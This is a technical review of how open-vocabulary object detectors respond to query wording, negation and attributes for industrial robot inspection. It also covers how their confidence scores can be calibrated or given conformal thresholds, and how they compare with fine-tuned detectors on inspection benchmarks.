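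Here A is the mix from the original words, B is the mix from the added words, and m is the share of attention that the added words receive. The mix changes by m × (B − A). This change can raise or lower the score for "person", depending on its direction as well as its size, so adding "clothes" can help a detector even if adding "bag" hurts it. When Zhang and colleagues removed names from the query of a large Grounding DINO model, predictions based on the direction of the change had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the measured score changes.

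AP changes when boxes swap ranks as well as when people are missed, so a 3-point change in AP does not mean that the detector lost 3% of the people. Kim and colleagues counted how many people each detector found with "person" alone but lost when the list also named belongings. When a matching box counted regardless of its score, the average loss was 0.4% for Grounding DINO and GLIP and 0.8% for OmDet-Turbo. With the longer lists, the detectors also found some people they had missed with "person" alone, about 1.2% of the total for GLIP.

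The losses grow when the robot discards low-scoring detections. At a threshold of 0.25, the average loss was 1.4% for Grounding DINO, 0.9% for GLIP and 3.1% for OmDet-Turbo. At 0.5, these figures rose to 3.3%, 2.5% and 11.4%, and OmDet-Turbo lost 36% of its detections with one query set. OWLv2 lost no one at 0.25, but at 0.5 it detected no one, so there was no loss to measure. Copying a threshold from one detector to another could therefore do more harm than choosing a poor query set.

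### Found but badly ranked

The belongings were much harder to detect than the people. With the full list, Grounding DINO had an AR of 76.5 for gloves but an AP of 0.55. It drew good boxes around most of the gloves but ranked them below so many wrong boxes that no threshold could separate the two. The other names on the list also affected Grounding DINO's results more for belongings than for people. Its AP for shoes was 22.8 with "shoes" alone, 13.1 with "person" added and 6.8 with the full list, while OWLv2 scored 24.2 in all three cases.

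Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the detectors on forest pictures, always using the full list as the query. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves most of the model unchanged. Fine-tuning Grounding DINO took less than five hours on one graphics card. Its AP for gloves rose to 34.3 while AR rose only to 79.3, so the training mainly improved the ranking. Averaged over the five belongings, AP rose from 6.5 to 51.9 for Grounding DINO and from 17.6 to 54.6 for OWLv2.

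Fine-tuning also reduced the effect of swapping belongings on the AP for people, to between 0.7 and 2.6 points in the fusion detectors. But it made these detectors depend on the list used in training. The fine-tuned GLIP scored 70.3 for clothes with the full list and 22.1 with "clothes" alone. A plant that fine-tunes a fusion detector should therefore keep using the training list on its rounds, even when it needs to detect only one of the targets.

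The same pattern appears in false reports. The researchers counted "person" detections that scored at least 0.25 in 4,400 pictures without people:

| Detector | Original, "person" | Original, full list | Fine-tuned, "person" | Fine-tuned, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 3,977 | 1,467 | 5,172 | 301 |
| GLIP | 89,942 | 91,457 | 27,913 | 3,172 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 3,686 | 2,642 | 3,790 | 1,375 |
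| OWLv2 | 0 | 0 | 216 | 216 |

When "person" was the only name in the query, about three-quarters of Grounding DINO's false reports were on belongings. Fine-tuning helped only when the query also named those belongings. After fine-tuning, GLIP had the highest AP for people, 67.9 against Grounding DINO's 64.3, but it made ten times as many false reports as Grounding DINO with the full list of names. OWLv2's counts of zero false reports are less impressive because it also gave low scores to real people.

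### Other names for the same target

Renaming the target had larger effects than changing its companions. Kim and colleagues kept the belongings on the list, replaced "person" with another word, and measured AP for people again, here without fine-tuning:

| Word used | Grounding DINO | GLIP | OmDet-Turbo | OWLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 57.8 | 56.8 | 54.3 | 58.0 |
| people | 59.0 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 56.8 |
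| hiker | 58.6 | 22.2 | 52.6 | 56.5 |
| victim | 58.9 | 49.8 | 47.1 | 54.5 |
| body | 54.5 | 51.9 | 20.1 | 54.9 |

The query "hiker" cut GLIP's score by more than half but hardly affected the other detectors, and "body" did the same to OmDet-Turbo. An operator therefore can't use experience with one detector to judge which words are safe with another. OWLv2 was steady across words for people, but its AP for clothes fell from 24.4 to 15.3 when the query was "clothing". Grounding DINO scored 31.3 with "garment" but only 4.1 with "clothes".

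Fine-tuning only partly fixed this. Grounding DINO's score for "clothing" rose from 3.8 to 68.4, although the word in the training list was "clothes". But GLIP still scored only 20.7 for "hiker", and Grounding DINO's score for "missing person" fell from 53.7 to 39.3.

Some of these words differ in meaning as well as form, since not every person is a victim. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *LexiDet-OVD*, tested wordings meant to be equivalent, such as "bicycle", "bike", "bicycles" and "a photo of a bicycle". They used 30 kinds of object from MS-COCO and 30 from LVIS, and measured the gap in AP at an IoU of 0.5 between the best and worst wording for each kind. On the LVIS objects, the average gap was 29.9 points for Grounding DINO, 13.0 for YOLO-World, 12.2 for OWL-ViT and 5.1 for OWLv2. Two wordings chosen at random would usually differ by less, because these figures compare the extremes.

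Wording also matters much more for some objects than it does on average. YOLO-World's gap for "stepladder" was 73.3 points, though only five pictures contained one. Sometimes the wording changes only the score. OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person at a food truck for both "human" and "person", but scored it 0.087 for "human" and 0.199 for "person", so a threshold of 0.1 would keep the box only for "person".

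The closest test to an industrial site is by Madaschi, Taherian and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–Language Models in Construction*. They chose 48 objects found on indoor and outdoor construction sites and took three pictures of each: one with the object prominent, one with it small, and one with it partly hidden. They ran Grounding DINO with a threshold of 0.25, and accepted any box with an IoU of at least 0.25, a lenient rule meant to be fair to small objects. They then compared five ways of naming each object:

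| Wording | Example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday name | construction barrier | 44.8% | 75.2% | 56.1% |
| Synonym | barricade | 45.1% | 72.0% | 55.5% |
| Technical term | impact barrier | 39.5% | 62.2% | 48.3% |
| Plural of the technical term | impact barriers | 34.7% | 65.7% | 45.4% |
| Definition | "energy-absorbing device installed in front of a rigid object…" | 23.0% | 49.6% | 31.4% |

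Queries that used technical terms from industry standards found fewer objects and raised more false alarms than queries that used everyday names. This may be partly because the terms differ in meaning, as "impact barrier" is a narrower term than "construction barrier". The difference between everyday names and synonyms is too small to mean much with 144 pictures. Even with the best wording, more than half of the reported detections were wrong.

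Naming several objects at once lowered the overall F1 score only from 56.1% to 55.0%, but F1 rose by 3 points indoors and fell by 5.5 points outdoors. Adding the name of a similar-looking but absent object gave an F1 of 55.7%, though in one picture the detector then labelled something else as a duct.

The result for technical terms matters for industrial plants because their maintenance systems list equipment under those terms. Software that copied its queries from an equipment register could easily end up with worse wording than a technician would use.

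### Attributes and level of detail

In a query such as "corroded flange", the adjective often matters more to an inspector than the object. The FG-OVD benchmark tests whether models respond to such attribute words. According to *DSAA* (2026), it gives each object one correct description and up to ten wrong ones that differ only in their attribute words. The wrong descriptions change three attributes in the easiest set and only one in the hardest (*GUIDED*, 2026). Separate sets cover colour, material, pattern and transparency.

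CLIP scored 12.0 on the hardest set and 58.5 on the easiest, according to *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026). A random guess among 11 descriptions would be right about 9% of the time, so CLIP did little better than chance on the hardest set. FG-CLIP, a version trained with labelled boxes, scored 46.1 on that set.

Detectors can learn attributes, but fine-tuning does not always help much. *SL-Ground* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised its own detector's average AP on the benchmark from 18.0 to 61.6. It also cites an earlier result in which fine-tuning raised Grounding DINO's score only from 33.5 to 34.0. The two detectors may differ in their earlier training and other details, so the comparison does not show why fine-tuning helped one much more than the other. The benchmark's attributes do not include corrosion or whether a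 valve is open.

The newest detectors also struggle with narrow categories. Carion and colleagues found that SAM 3 on its own had difficulty identifying specific types of aircraft and telling similar foods apart.

Names can be too broad as well as too narrow. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested two ways of using CLIP-style models to recognise broad groups such as "feline". One used the broad name as the query, and the other queried every specific name in the group, such as "leopard" and "lion", and took the highest score. The second method raised AP from 24.9 to 58.7 for a small CLIP model, and by even more for a much larger model, from 32.7 to 74.9. Xu and colleagues found that web captions mention moderately specific names more often than broad ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

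They also found that a correct but brief text often scored lower than a detailed caption with one wrong noun. The similarity score measures how closely a text resembles the kind of caption that would accompany the picture, not whether the text is true.

These were whole-image models, and the evidence on detectors is less clear. Thakur and Singhal recorded large drops in performance for broad names, but in a test on bicycles, their scoring counted a bus found for "vehicle" as an error. Still, an operator looking for safety equipment would be wise to query "fire extinguisher", "eyewash station" and "spill kit" rather than "safety equipment".

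Results are also worse for long descriptions, at least with older detectors. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *What "Not" to Detect*, compared results by description length on a benchmark of described objects. OWL-ViT's AP fell from 20.7 for descriptions of one to three words to 5.3 for those of ten or more. Grounding DINO's AP fell from 22.6 to 16.5, while that of the general model Qwen2.5-VL fell only from 18.2 to 16.0. Longer descriptions may also refer to harder targets, so length is not the only possible cause.

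### Word order and negation

*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) cites earlier findings that vision-language models can treat a caption much like an unordered bag of words. Such a model would treat "a hose on a ladder" and "a ladder on a hose" as almost equivalent. To detect a ladder on a hot pipe, querying "ladder" and "pipe" separately and having software compare the positions of the boxes is safer. The comparison is still not conclusive, because a ladder standing in front of a pipe also overlaps it in the image.

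Negation is a more serious problem, because a query like "valve without a handle" describes the fault itself. Pokhrel and colleagues report a test in which CLIP had to choose the correct caption for a picture from four. It was right 69.1% of the time when the correct caption described only things that were present, but 6.8% of the time when the caption only stated that something was absent. This is below the 25% expected from random choice, because naming an object makes a caption more similar to pictures of that object, even when the word before it is "no".

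Kang and colleagues found the same error in detectors, which returned identical boxes for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard". Grounding DINO had an AP of 54.0 on a set of negated descriptions, but 36.8 under a stricter measure that penalises a detector for putting the same box on two contradictory descriptions. Its false-positive rate was 63.2%. Qwen2.5-VL, a larger general model with 7 billion parameters, did no better, scoring 35.9 on the stricter measure, though newer models may improve on this.

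Detectors handle negation poorly partly because captions seldom say what is missing. Negation words make up about 0.08% of LAION-400M, a widely used collection of web captions. The detectors also give little weight to "not" when they process it separately from the word it modifies. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Grounding DINO on 91,110 captions rich in negation and merged each "not" with its phrase. The stricter score rose to 47.6 and the false-positive rate fell to 44.1%, a clear improvement, but that rate is still far too high for a safety check.

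Pokhrel and colleagues had more success by removing the negation before matching the text to the picture. Their method splits "a kitchen with no toaster" into "a kitchen" and "toaster", matches each to the picture, and lowers the score if there is evidence of a toaster. With one version of CLIP, accuracy on the four-caption test rose from 24.8% to 82.4%. The best results depend on comparing the competing captions, which a robot with a single query does not have. The method also checks only whether an object is present, so it cannot determine, for instance, whether the fruit is in the bowl.

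A plant can apply the same idea by querying a detector for "valve" and "valve handle" and having software report any valve with no handle box next to it. Each handle the detector misses would cause a false alarm, so a detector that finds 90% of handles would lead to about 100 false reports per 1,000 intact valves. If a handle is missing and the detector mistakes a pipe bracket for it, the software would miss the fault. The check is therefore only as good as the detection of handles, which a site can measure with ordinary pictures.

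### Choosing the query

For routine rounds, the best-supported remedy is a fixed list of queries tested on the site's own pictures. The tester would try several short names for each target, compare misses and false alarms at the threshold the robot will use, and confirm the best name on pictures not used to choose it. With a fusion detector, the test has to use the complete list, since a name that works alone may work badly alongside others. Changing the model, the list or the fine-tuning requires a new test.

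The gain from choosing better wording depends on the detector. On the LVIS objects, Thakur and Singhal found that the best wording for each object gave Grounding DINO an AP of 64.9, compared with 51.6 for the average wording. OWLv2 improved only from 71.6 to 73.8. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers used the test answers to choose the best wording. Using a fixed list of queries also gives up some of the flexibility that makes these detectors attractive. An operator can still type a new query during a round, but should try a few names for the object before concluding from an empty result that it is absent.

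Running the detector with several synonyms and combining the boxes can reduce the effect of a poorly chosen word. Thakur and Singhal gave more weight to boxes that several wordings produced. Compared with the average for a single wording, this raised AP on the LVIS objects by 5.0 points for Grounding DINO and 3.4 for OWL-ViT, but lowered it by 2.4 for OWLv2. The detector had to run once for each wording. They tested only pictures that contained the target, so the results don't measure how many extra false alarms the synonyms would cause in pictures without it.

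Agreement between wordings can also be misleading, because the model may miss the same object with all of them. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026), CLIP chose among boxes from a conventional detector. Averaging several wordings made its choices more consistent but no more accurate.

A language model can also write a fuller description of the target. More descriptive queries have helped CLIP, but the definitions in the construction study did much worse than plain names. Those definitions came from standards, though, and a language model might write something closer to a web caption. Carion and colleagues instead use a language model to check SAM 3's result, and if the phrase has failed, it can try a simpler and more general one. At a plant, a language model is probably most useful for suggesting short alternative names, which a person then tests.

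Example images, which worked well for OWL-ViT on everyday objects, avoid the need to choose words, but they leave unclear which feature of the example matters. A picture of a rusty red flange could stand for flanges, red things or rust. *CASE* (2026) tested SAM 3 on tasks where the examples had to convey an attribute or an exclusion, and found that SAM 3 often missed valid targets. Adding examples of what to exclude was also unreliable, because it sometimes suppressed the real targets along with the distractors. The paper's own model, designed for this task, gave its most consistent results with both kinds of example.

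## Does a high confidence score mean that the target is in view?

A high confidence score does not establish that the valve a robot came to inspect is in view, because the box may be on a different valve. The score helps to rank the boxes in a picture, but the same score can indicate different levels of reliability depending on the object's size, the query and the detector. Labelled pictures from the site can partly correct for this and can yield a threshold with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee holds only for new pictures that resemble the labelled ones.

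### What a score should mean

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Suppose a detector makes 200 detections with scores near 0.8 and 200 with scores near 0.3. If 160 of the first group and 60 of the second are right, the detector is calibrated. If only 100 and 20 are right, it is overconfident by 0.30 in the first group and 0.20 in the second. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of detections in each group. In the overconfident case, it is 0.25.

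Average precision (AP) depends only on how a detector's scores rank its detections. Halving every score of a well-calibrated detector would ruin its calibration but leave its AP unchanged, so a good AP is not evidence that the scores can be read as probabilities.

In open-vocabulary detectors, the score depends strongly on the size of the object. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested three detectors on eight kinds of object from MS-COCO. Grounding DINO's mean score was 0.18 for small objects and 0.52 for large ones, and YOLO-World's gap was wider. A threshold of 0.129 was needed to find half of the small objects, compared with 0.476 for half of the large ones. The scores were too low for objects of every size, especially small ones. A distant gauge looks small in the image, so a low score is weak evidence that the detection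 is wrong.

The score also depends on how the prompt is worded. For the same large objects, the mean score fell from 0.40 with a specific name such as "a dog" to 0.19 with "an object". In tests on agricultural images, *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) found that the best threshold differed by model: 0.41 for SAM 3, 0.30 for Grounding DINO, 0.24 for YOLO-World and 0.10 for OWLv2.

### Three questions and one number

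Suppose that a robot photographs valve V-102 and the detector returns a score of 0.8 for "valve". The operator might take this as the answer to any of three questions:

- Is there a valve in the picture?
- Is V-102 visible?
- Does the box fit the valve it marks?

Suppose scaffolding hides the target valve, V-102, but the neighbouring V-103 is in plain view. A detector prompted with "valve" can correctly draw a box around V-103, because nothing in its input distinguishes one valve from the other. SAM 3's presence score addresses only whether any valve is in view. Benchmarks test that and whether the box is on a valve, but not whether it is on V-102, because a box on any object of the right kind counts as correct.

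### Hiding the target behind similar objects

Yuanzhi He (2026), in *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, tested how well scores answer the second question. In a simulator, a fixed camera looked at a soup can, a milk carton or a can of tomato sauce, with 3 to 12 other food items in front of it. The simulator knows the shape and position of everything in the scene, so it can count the target's visible pixels without a detector. The target counted as visible if at least 40 pixels showed, and as reported if Grounding DINO's highest score exceeded 0.35. These are the results for 75 scenes at each level of clutter:

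| Objects in front of the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target visible from the fixed camera | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Target visible from the best of 24 camera positions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding DINO's mean score, fixed camera | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Grounding DINO reports the target, fixed camera | 95% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

With 12 objects in the way, moving the camera raised the share of scenes with a visible target by 88 percentage points. The share in which Grounding DINO reported the target rose by only 8 points, because it was already 92% before the camera moved. A robot that moves its camera only when the score is low would not have moved it in about nine out of ten scenes where the target was hidden.

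The high scores came from other objects of the same kind. When the target was hidden, none of Grounding DINO's confident boxes matched it. Even when the target was in full view, only 29% did, because the boxes tended to enclose the whole group of objects.

OWLv2 and SAM 3 did better on this last point, and their scores responded more to what the camera could see:

| Detector | Correlation between score and visible area | Mean score, 3 → 12 objects in front | Confident boxes on the target, 3 → 12 | Chance that a visible target outscores a hidden one |
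|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.00 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 29% → 0% | 50% |
| OWLv2 | 0.45 | 0.12 → 0.04 | 100% → 0% | 76% |
| SAM 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.05 | 100% → 0% | 46% |

An uninformative score would get 50% in the last column. SAM 3 does no better, partly because 221 of its 300 presence scores were at the minimum of 0.05. OWLv2's score, at 76%, is informative but hard to use. With a threshold low enough to keep 95% of the scenes with a visible target, OWLv2 also reported the target in 95% of the scenes with 12 objects in front.

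Scores could also fall while the target stayed in view. When He arranged the objects in a ring that left the line of sight clear, the share of scenes in which Grounding DINO reported the target fell from 100% to about 40% as the ring grew.

An inspection robot usually has an approximate position for its target, so its software could reject boxes that are too far away. This check helped little in these scenes because whatever hid the target appeared in the same part of the image. For OWLv2, distance from the expected position separated visible from hidden targets 72% of the time when that position was exact, and 53% of the time when it was off by about 10 pixels. The check should work better for V-103, which stands beside V-102 rather than in front of it.

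The simulated scenes were harder than many inspection pictures. The images measured 224 by 224 pixels, and in the ring layout a fully visible target covered about 209 pixels, a patch roughly 14 pixels across. The low resolution may explain why SAM 3's mean score was only 0.25 even with the target in view. The layout was also close to a worst case because similar objects stood directly in front of the target. In a second simulator, where household objects hid one another in ordinary clutter, Grounding DINO's mean score was still almost the same for the least visible quarter of targets (0.44) as for the most visible quarter (0.47).

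### Is the detector at fault, or the robot?

One objection to this study is that the detector was often correct, because the query named a kind of object and another object of that kind was in plain view. On this view, much of the fault is in the robot's software, which treated "there is a soup can here" as if it meant "the soup can you want is visible". Better detector scores would not fix this. The software would have to identify the individual object, for example by reading the tag on a valve.

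A test of Grounding DINO on real video supports the objection only in part. It used 2,898 frames from 40 clips in DAVIS, a collection in which people have outlined one main object in every frame. The mean score fell from 0.73 for fully visible objects to 0.53 when the visible area was below 30% of its usual size. But in the 138 frames below that threshold, the detector still reported the object 99% of the time, and 94% of those boxes were off the target.

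In 39 of the 138 frames, the clip contained another object of the same kind, and the box was never on the target. The objection applies to those frames, but the other 99 came from clips with only one such object, and the box matched it in just 8% of them. Some of the unmatched boxes were presumably false detections. Others may have been roughly right, since a box around the whole of a half-hidden object can fail the IoU rule if the reference outline covers only the visible part. The visible area also shrinks when an object moves away from the camera, so not all of these frames show an object behind something else.

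### Looking again from another position

Taking more pictures helped much more than interpreting one score. In another 40 scenes, five similar objects hid a soup can from the fixed camera. The software searched other camera positions, chose the three views with the highest presence scores, and combined SAM 3's outlines with depth measurements to estimate the can's position. This raised the share of scenes in which it could locate the can from 5% with the fixed view to 100%.

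The estimated position was within 10 centimetres of the true position in 58% of the scenes, compared with 2% for the fixed view. The median error was 9.8 centimetres, which is more than the width of a soup can. This is too inaccurate for a robot hand but may be accurate enough to point a zoom lens. The study did not use a physical robot or measure the time or energy the extra views would take.

The confidence scores did not reveal a hidden target in a single view, but they were also used to choose among several views of the same scene. They may be better suited to comparing views, since the object and the query stay the same. However, the experiment does not separate the benefit of choosing good views from that of combining them.

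### Correcting the scores

Recalibration replaces each score with a better estimate of the chance that the detection is right. An engineer runs the detector on labelled pictures, records which detections are correct, fits a rule that maps scores to the observed success rates, and checks the rule on other labelled pictures. One simple rule, temperature scaling, converts each score s to its log-odds, log[s/(1 − s)], divides by a fitted number T, and converts the result back to a score. For example, a score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20. If T is 2, the log-odds become 1.10, which gives a new score of 0.75.

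Incomplete labels make a detector look overconfident, because correct detections of unlabelled objects count as errors. Experts who reviewed a sample of MS-COCO pictures found that the original labels missed 13.1% of the objects (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*).

Recalibration cannot add information that the score lacks. In the scenes with 12 objects in front, Grounding DINO's scores were much the same whether or not the target was visible. If they were calibrated to give the probability that the target is visible, they would be about 0.12 in every one of these scenes. That would be correct on average but would not help a robot decide when to look again.

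Correcting informative scores involves trade-offs. Soon and Hsieh raised the scores of small objects with a formula that needs no labels. The calibration error for small objects fell from 0.102 to 0.047, and more of them reached the top ten detections in pictures with objects of mixed sizes. But AP fell from 50.0 to 47.6, because the formula also raised the scores of false alarms.

A confidence correction fitted on clear images may not help when visibility is poor. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used clear satellite images to fit temperature scaling to models, then tested them under simulated cloud. The average calibration error was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. Steam or a dirty lens could have a similar effect in a plant.

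*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which ignores the model's own score. It finds the labelled cases most similar to the new picture and query, and estimates the chance of success from how often the model was right on them. If there are few similar cases, the method marks the estimate as uncertain, and the robot can ask a question or move an obstacle before it acts. The method was tested on descriptions of particular objects, so it addresses the second question directly.

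With the Molmo model, this improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones from 69.5 to 80.9 on a scale like AP, while the share of correct answers rose only from 78.3% to 79.6%. It therefore mainly helps show which answers to trust. Labelled cases from a different kind of scene did no harm, but the clear gains came from cases that matched the task, which should suit a robot that returns to the same stops.

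### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses labelled pictures to set a threshold that keeps the rate of a chosen error below a chosen limit. It does not require calibrated scores. For an alarm that should miss at most 5% of leaks, the steps are:

1. Collect n pictures of leaks that played no part in training the detector.
2. Run the detector and record the highest score in each picture.
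3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
4. Multiply 0.05 by n + 1 and round down to get k.
5. Raise an alarm whenever a new picture scores at least as high as the k-th lowest score.

With 199 leak pictures, k is 10. If a new leak picture comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the sorted order. The chance that it falls below the tenth-lowest score is therefore at most 10 in 200, or 5%. The method needs at least 19 leak pictures for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. With fewer, k is zero and every picture sets off the alarm.

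*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) applied this method to two fixed-list detectors. At a threshold of 0.5, the first missed 17.3% of the pictures with fire or smoke and the second 8.4%. With a 5% limit on misses, the conformal thresholds were typically 0.277 and 0.420, and both detectors missed just under 5%. They raised false alarms on 2.3% and 1.4% of the pictures with neither fire nor smoke. A 1% limit increased those false alarm rates to 9.2% and 6.9%.

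Strict limits on missed targets lead to many false alarms, partly because the detector draws no box for some targets. These targets score zero, so no useful threshold can recover them. The method limits misses but not false alarms, and for a rare hazard there could be far more false alarms than the operator can check.

The same idea extends to other errors. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, use it to set the score threshold, a margin around each box, and a list of possible names for each object. For one setting λ, where a larger value is more cautious, the rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

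[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on labelled picture i, such as the share of its objects that the detector missed. B is the largest possible loss, and α is the limit. With 199 pictures, a B of 1 and a limit of 10%, the losses may add up to at most 19, an average of about 9.5% per picture. This average is slightly below the limit to allow for the largest possible loss on the new picture. The proof also assumes that the detector always gives the same output for the same picture, but general models that write boxes as text often give different outputs.

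A list of possible names for an object can be safer than the single best name. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such lists on a four-legged robot that must keep further away from some things than from others. The robot keeps the largest distance that any name on the list requires. In 30 indoor trials, the single best name was right 58% of the time, and the list contained the right name 91% of the time, against a target of 90%. The robot still came too close to an obstacle in 5 of the trials and reached its goal in 14.

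### Why the guarantee can fail at a new site

The guarantee assumes that the labelled pictures and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Pictures from one plant are not exchangeable with pictures from another that has different cameras, lighting and equipment. Even at the same plant, a change of season, a new coat of paint or a change in how often each kind of target appears can break the assumption.

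*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held on images like those used for calibration but failed on images from a different source. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new source restored it. A plant may be able to label 1,000 pictures of valves, but probably not 1,000 of leaks, and staged leaks may not resemble real ones closely enough.

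Even at the original site, the guarantee holds only on average. At the 5% limit, Sandireddy's detectors missed more than 8% of the pictures that showed smoke without fire, but their better results on visible flames kept the average within the limit. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which deals with industrial defects, warns that a system can meet its average limit without ever catching a rare defect. A separate threshold for each defect would solve this in principle, but there are too few examples of rare defects to set a useful one.

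Wang and colleagues instead let the threshold change during use. After a short delay, a stronger model checks the robot's lists of names. When a list omits the correct name, later lists get longer; otherwise they get slightly shorter. The threshold can adjust to gradual changes this way, but the guarantee depends on the checker being right and the correct name already being in the robot's dictionary. The robot may keep no extra distance from a new kind of hazard until that hazard is in the dictionary.

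### Why it can fail with a new query

A guarantee on how often a model misses the right name can fail when names are added to the query set, even if the pictures stay the same. Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, studied five open-vocabulary segmenters, which assign a name to every pixel in a picture. Using a query set of 150 names, they set thresholds so that the list of possible names for a pixel would omit the right one at most 10% of the time. When the query set grew to 845 names, four of the segmenters omitted the right name for 13.8% to 15.4% of the pixels from the original 150 categories. The fifth produced lists that were more inclusive than the 10% limit required.

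This happened because each name's score depended on the other names in the query set. An operator would have had little warning, because one model's lists grew only from 1.91 to 2.16 names per pixel, when keeping the error within the limit would have required 3.47. Munim and colleagues fixed this by scoring each name against a constant set of reference names, which kept the error within the limit but made one of the models almost four times slower.

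Adding names to the query affects some detectors more than others. OWLv2's scores for the old names do not change, as in the forest tests. Grounding DINO also stayed within the limit when its query set grew from 80 to 1,204 names, but the software supplied the names in groups of 40, so the new names never shared a prompt with the old ones. This test used boxes that people had drawn and checked whether the right name was on the list for each box, so it does not guarantee that the detector would find the objects.

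Even when scores for the old names stay stable, the model can miss a newly added one. With the corrected scores, a threshold set on the original 150 names missed 34% of the pixels belonging to a typical added name. Calibrating across names as well as pictures brought this below 10%, but only when the labelled names were a random sample of all the names that might be requested, and the list of possible names for each pixel then grew to about 29. An operator who types "ladder" because someone has just reported one on a hot pipe does not meet that condition, because the report determined the choice of name.

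## How do these detectors perform in inspection tests?

In inspection tests, open-vocabulary detectors do best on familiar whole objects and worst on specialised parts and surface damage. Detectors trained on images from the task usually beat those given only names, often by a wide margin. General vision-language models have been better at judging whether an image shows a problem than at locating it.

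The tests use different pictures, scoring rules and baselines, so their scores are rarely directly comparable. Several tests are small, and in some, every picture contains something to find.

### Equipment filmed by a ground robot

The equipment test closest to an inspection round is by Abdalwhab, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are Open-Vocabulary Models Ready for Detection of MEP Elements on Construction Sites*. They steered a four-wheeled robot through an active construction site and marked ten kinds of mechanical, electrical and plumbing parts in 8,885 of its pictures. They then trained YOLO11 Nano, a very small fixed-list detector, on 70% of the pictures, used 20% to choose its best version, and kept 10% for testing. Three open-vocabulary detectors had to work without any training on the site's pictures. These are the F1 scores at an IoU of 0.5:

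| Detector | All ten kinds | Pump | Electrical panel | Valve | Cable tray fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 Nano, fine-tuned | 89% | 93% | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| Grounding DINO | 3.2% | 12.3% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Grounded SAM2 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Detic | 1.4% | 1.3% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |

YOLO11 Nano found 90% of the parts, and 87% of its detections were right, compared with 8.4% and 2% for Grounding DINO. YOLO11 Nano also ran at 23 pictures a second on a Jetson Orin Nano, a computer that a robot can easily carry. Grounding DINO has 67 times as many parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

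The true gap is probably smaller than this. All the pictures came from video of one site, sampled at ten frames a second. The researchers removed redundant frames, but if views of the same pump ended up in both the training and test pictures, YOLO11 Nano had an advantage that it would lose at another site. Some samples are also small. Only 124 pictures show a generator, so the test set probably contains about a dozen of those pictures.

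The open-vocabulary scores also look too low to be typical. Even with technical terms, Grounding DINO had an F1 of 48% in the construction test by Madaschi and colleagues. That test counted less accurate boxes as correct and used selected photographs, whereas the robot's pictures often show parts that are distant, partly hidden or blurred. These differences may not be enough to explain a gap of more than 40 points. Abdalwhab and colleagues do not report their queries or thresholds, and either could have had a large effect on the scores. A very low threshold would explain why so many detections were wrong, but not why the detector found so few parts.

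### What training examples change

Roboflow100-VL, the collection of 100 datasets on uncommon subjects, allows a fairer comparison because each model can be tested on the same pictures with different amounts of training. Its industrial datasets contain 29,758 pictures and 122 kinds of object. Robicheaux and colleagues published the first results in 2025, and Carion and colleagues later added SAM 3. These are the AP scores:

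| Training on the task | Detector | All 100 datasets | Industrial datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grounding DINO | 15.7 | 10.3 |
| None | SAM 3 | 15.2 | 9.0 |
| 10 examples of each kind | YOLOv8s (fixed-list) | 20.7 | 28.1 |
| 10 examples of each kind | Grounding DINO | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| 10 examples of each kind | SAM 3 | 36.5 | 40.4 |
| Full training sets | YOLOv8s (fixed-list) | 56.2 | – |
| Full training sets | SAM 3 | 61.6 | 68.4 |

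On industrial datasets, SAM 3 without examples does no better than the much older Grounding DINO, despite its large lead on ordinary benchmarks. Carion and colleagues attribute this to the specialised names in the datasets. With ten examples of each kind of object, SAM 3's score more than quadruples.

Training on the task matters more here than whether the detector is open-vocabulary. The type of detector matters most when examples are scarce. With ten examples of each kind, SAM 3 leads the small conventional detector by 16 points across all the datasets, but with the full training sets it leads by only 5 points. A plant with a few pictures of each part would therefore do best to fine-tune an open-vocabulary detector. If it has thousands of labelled pictures, a small conventional detector may be nearly as accurate and much faster.

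Putting the examples in the prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the industrial datasets, from 9.7 with names alone to 6.4 with example pictures and 6.8 with both pictures and written instructions. Newer general models may make better use of examples. The method of fine-tuning also matters. In the competition mentioned earlier, Grounding DINO with ordinary fine-tuning scored 37.8 on the industrial datasets, while the best entry scored 62.3.

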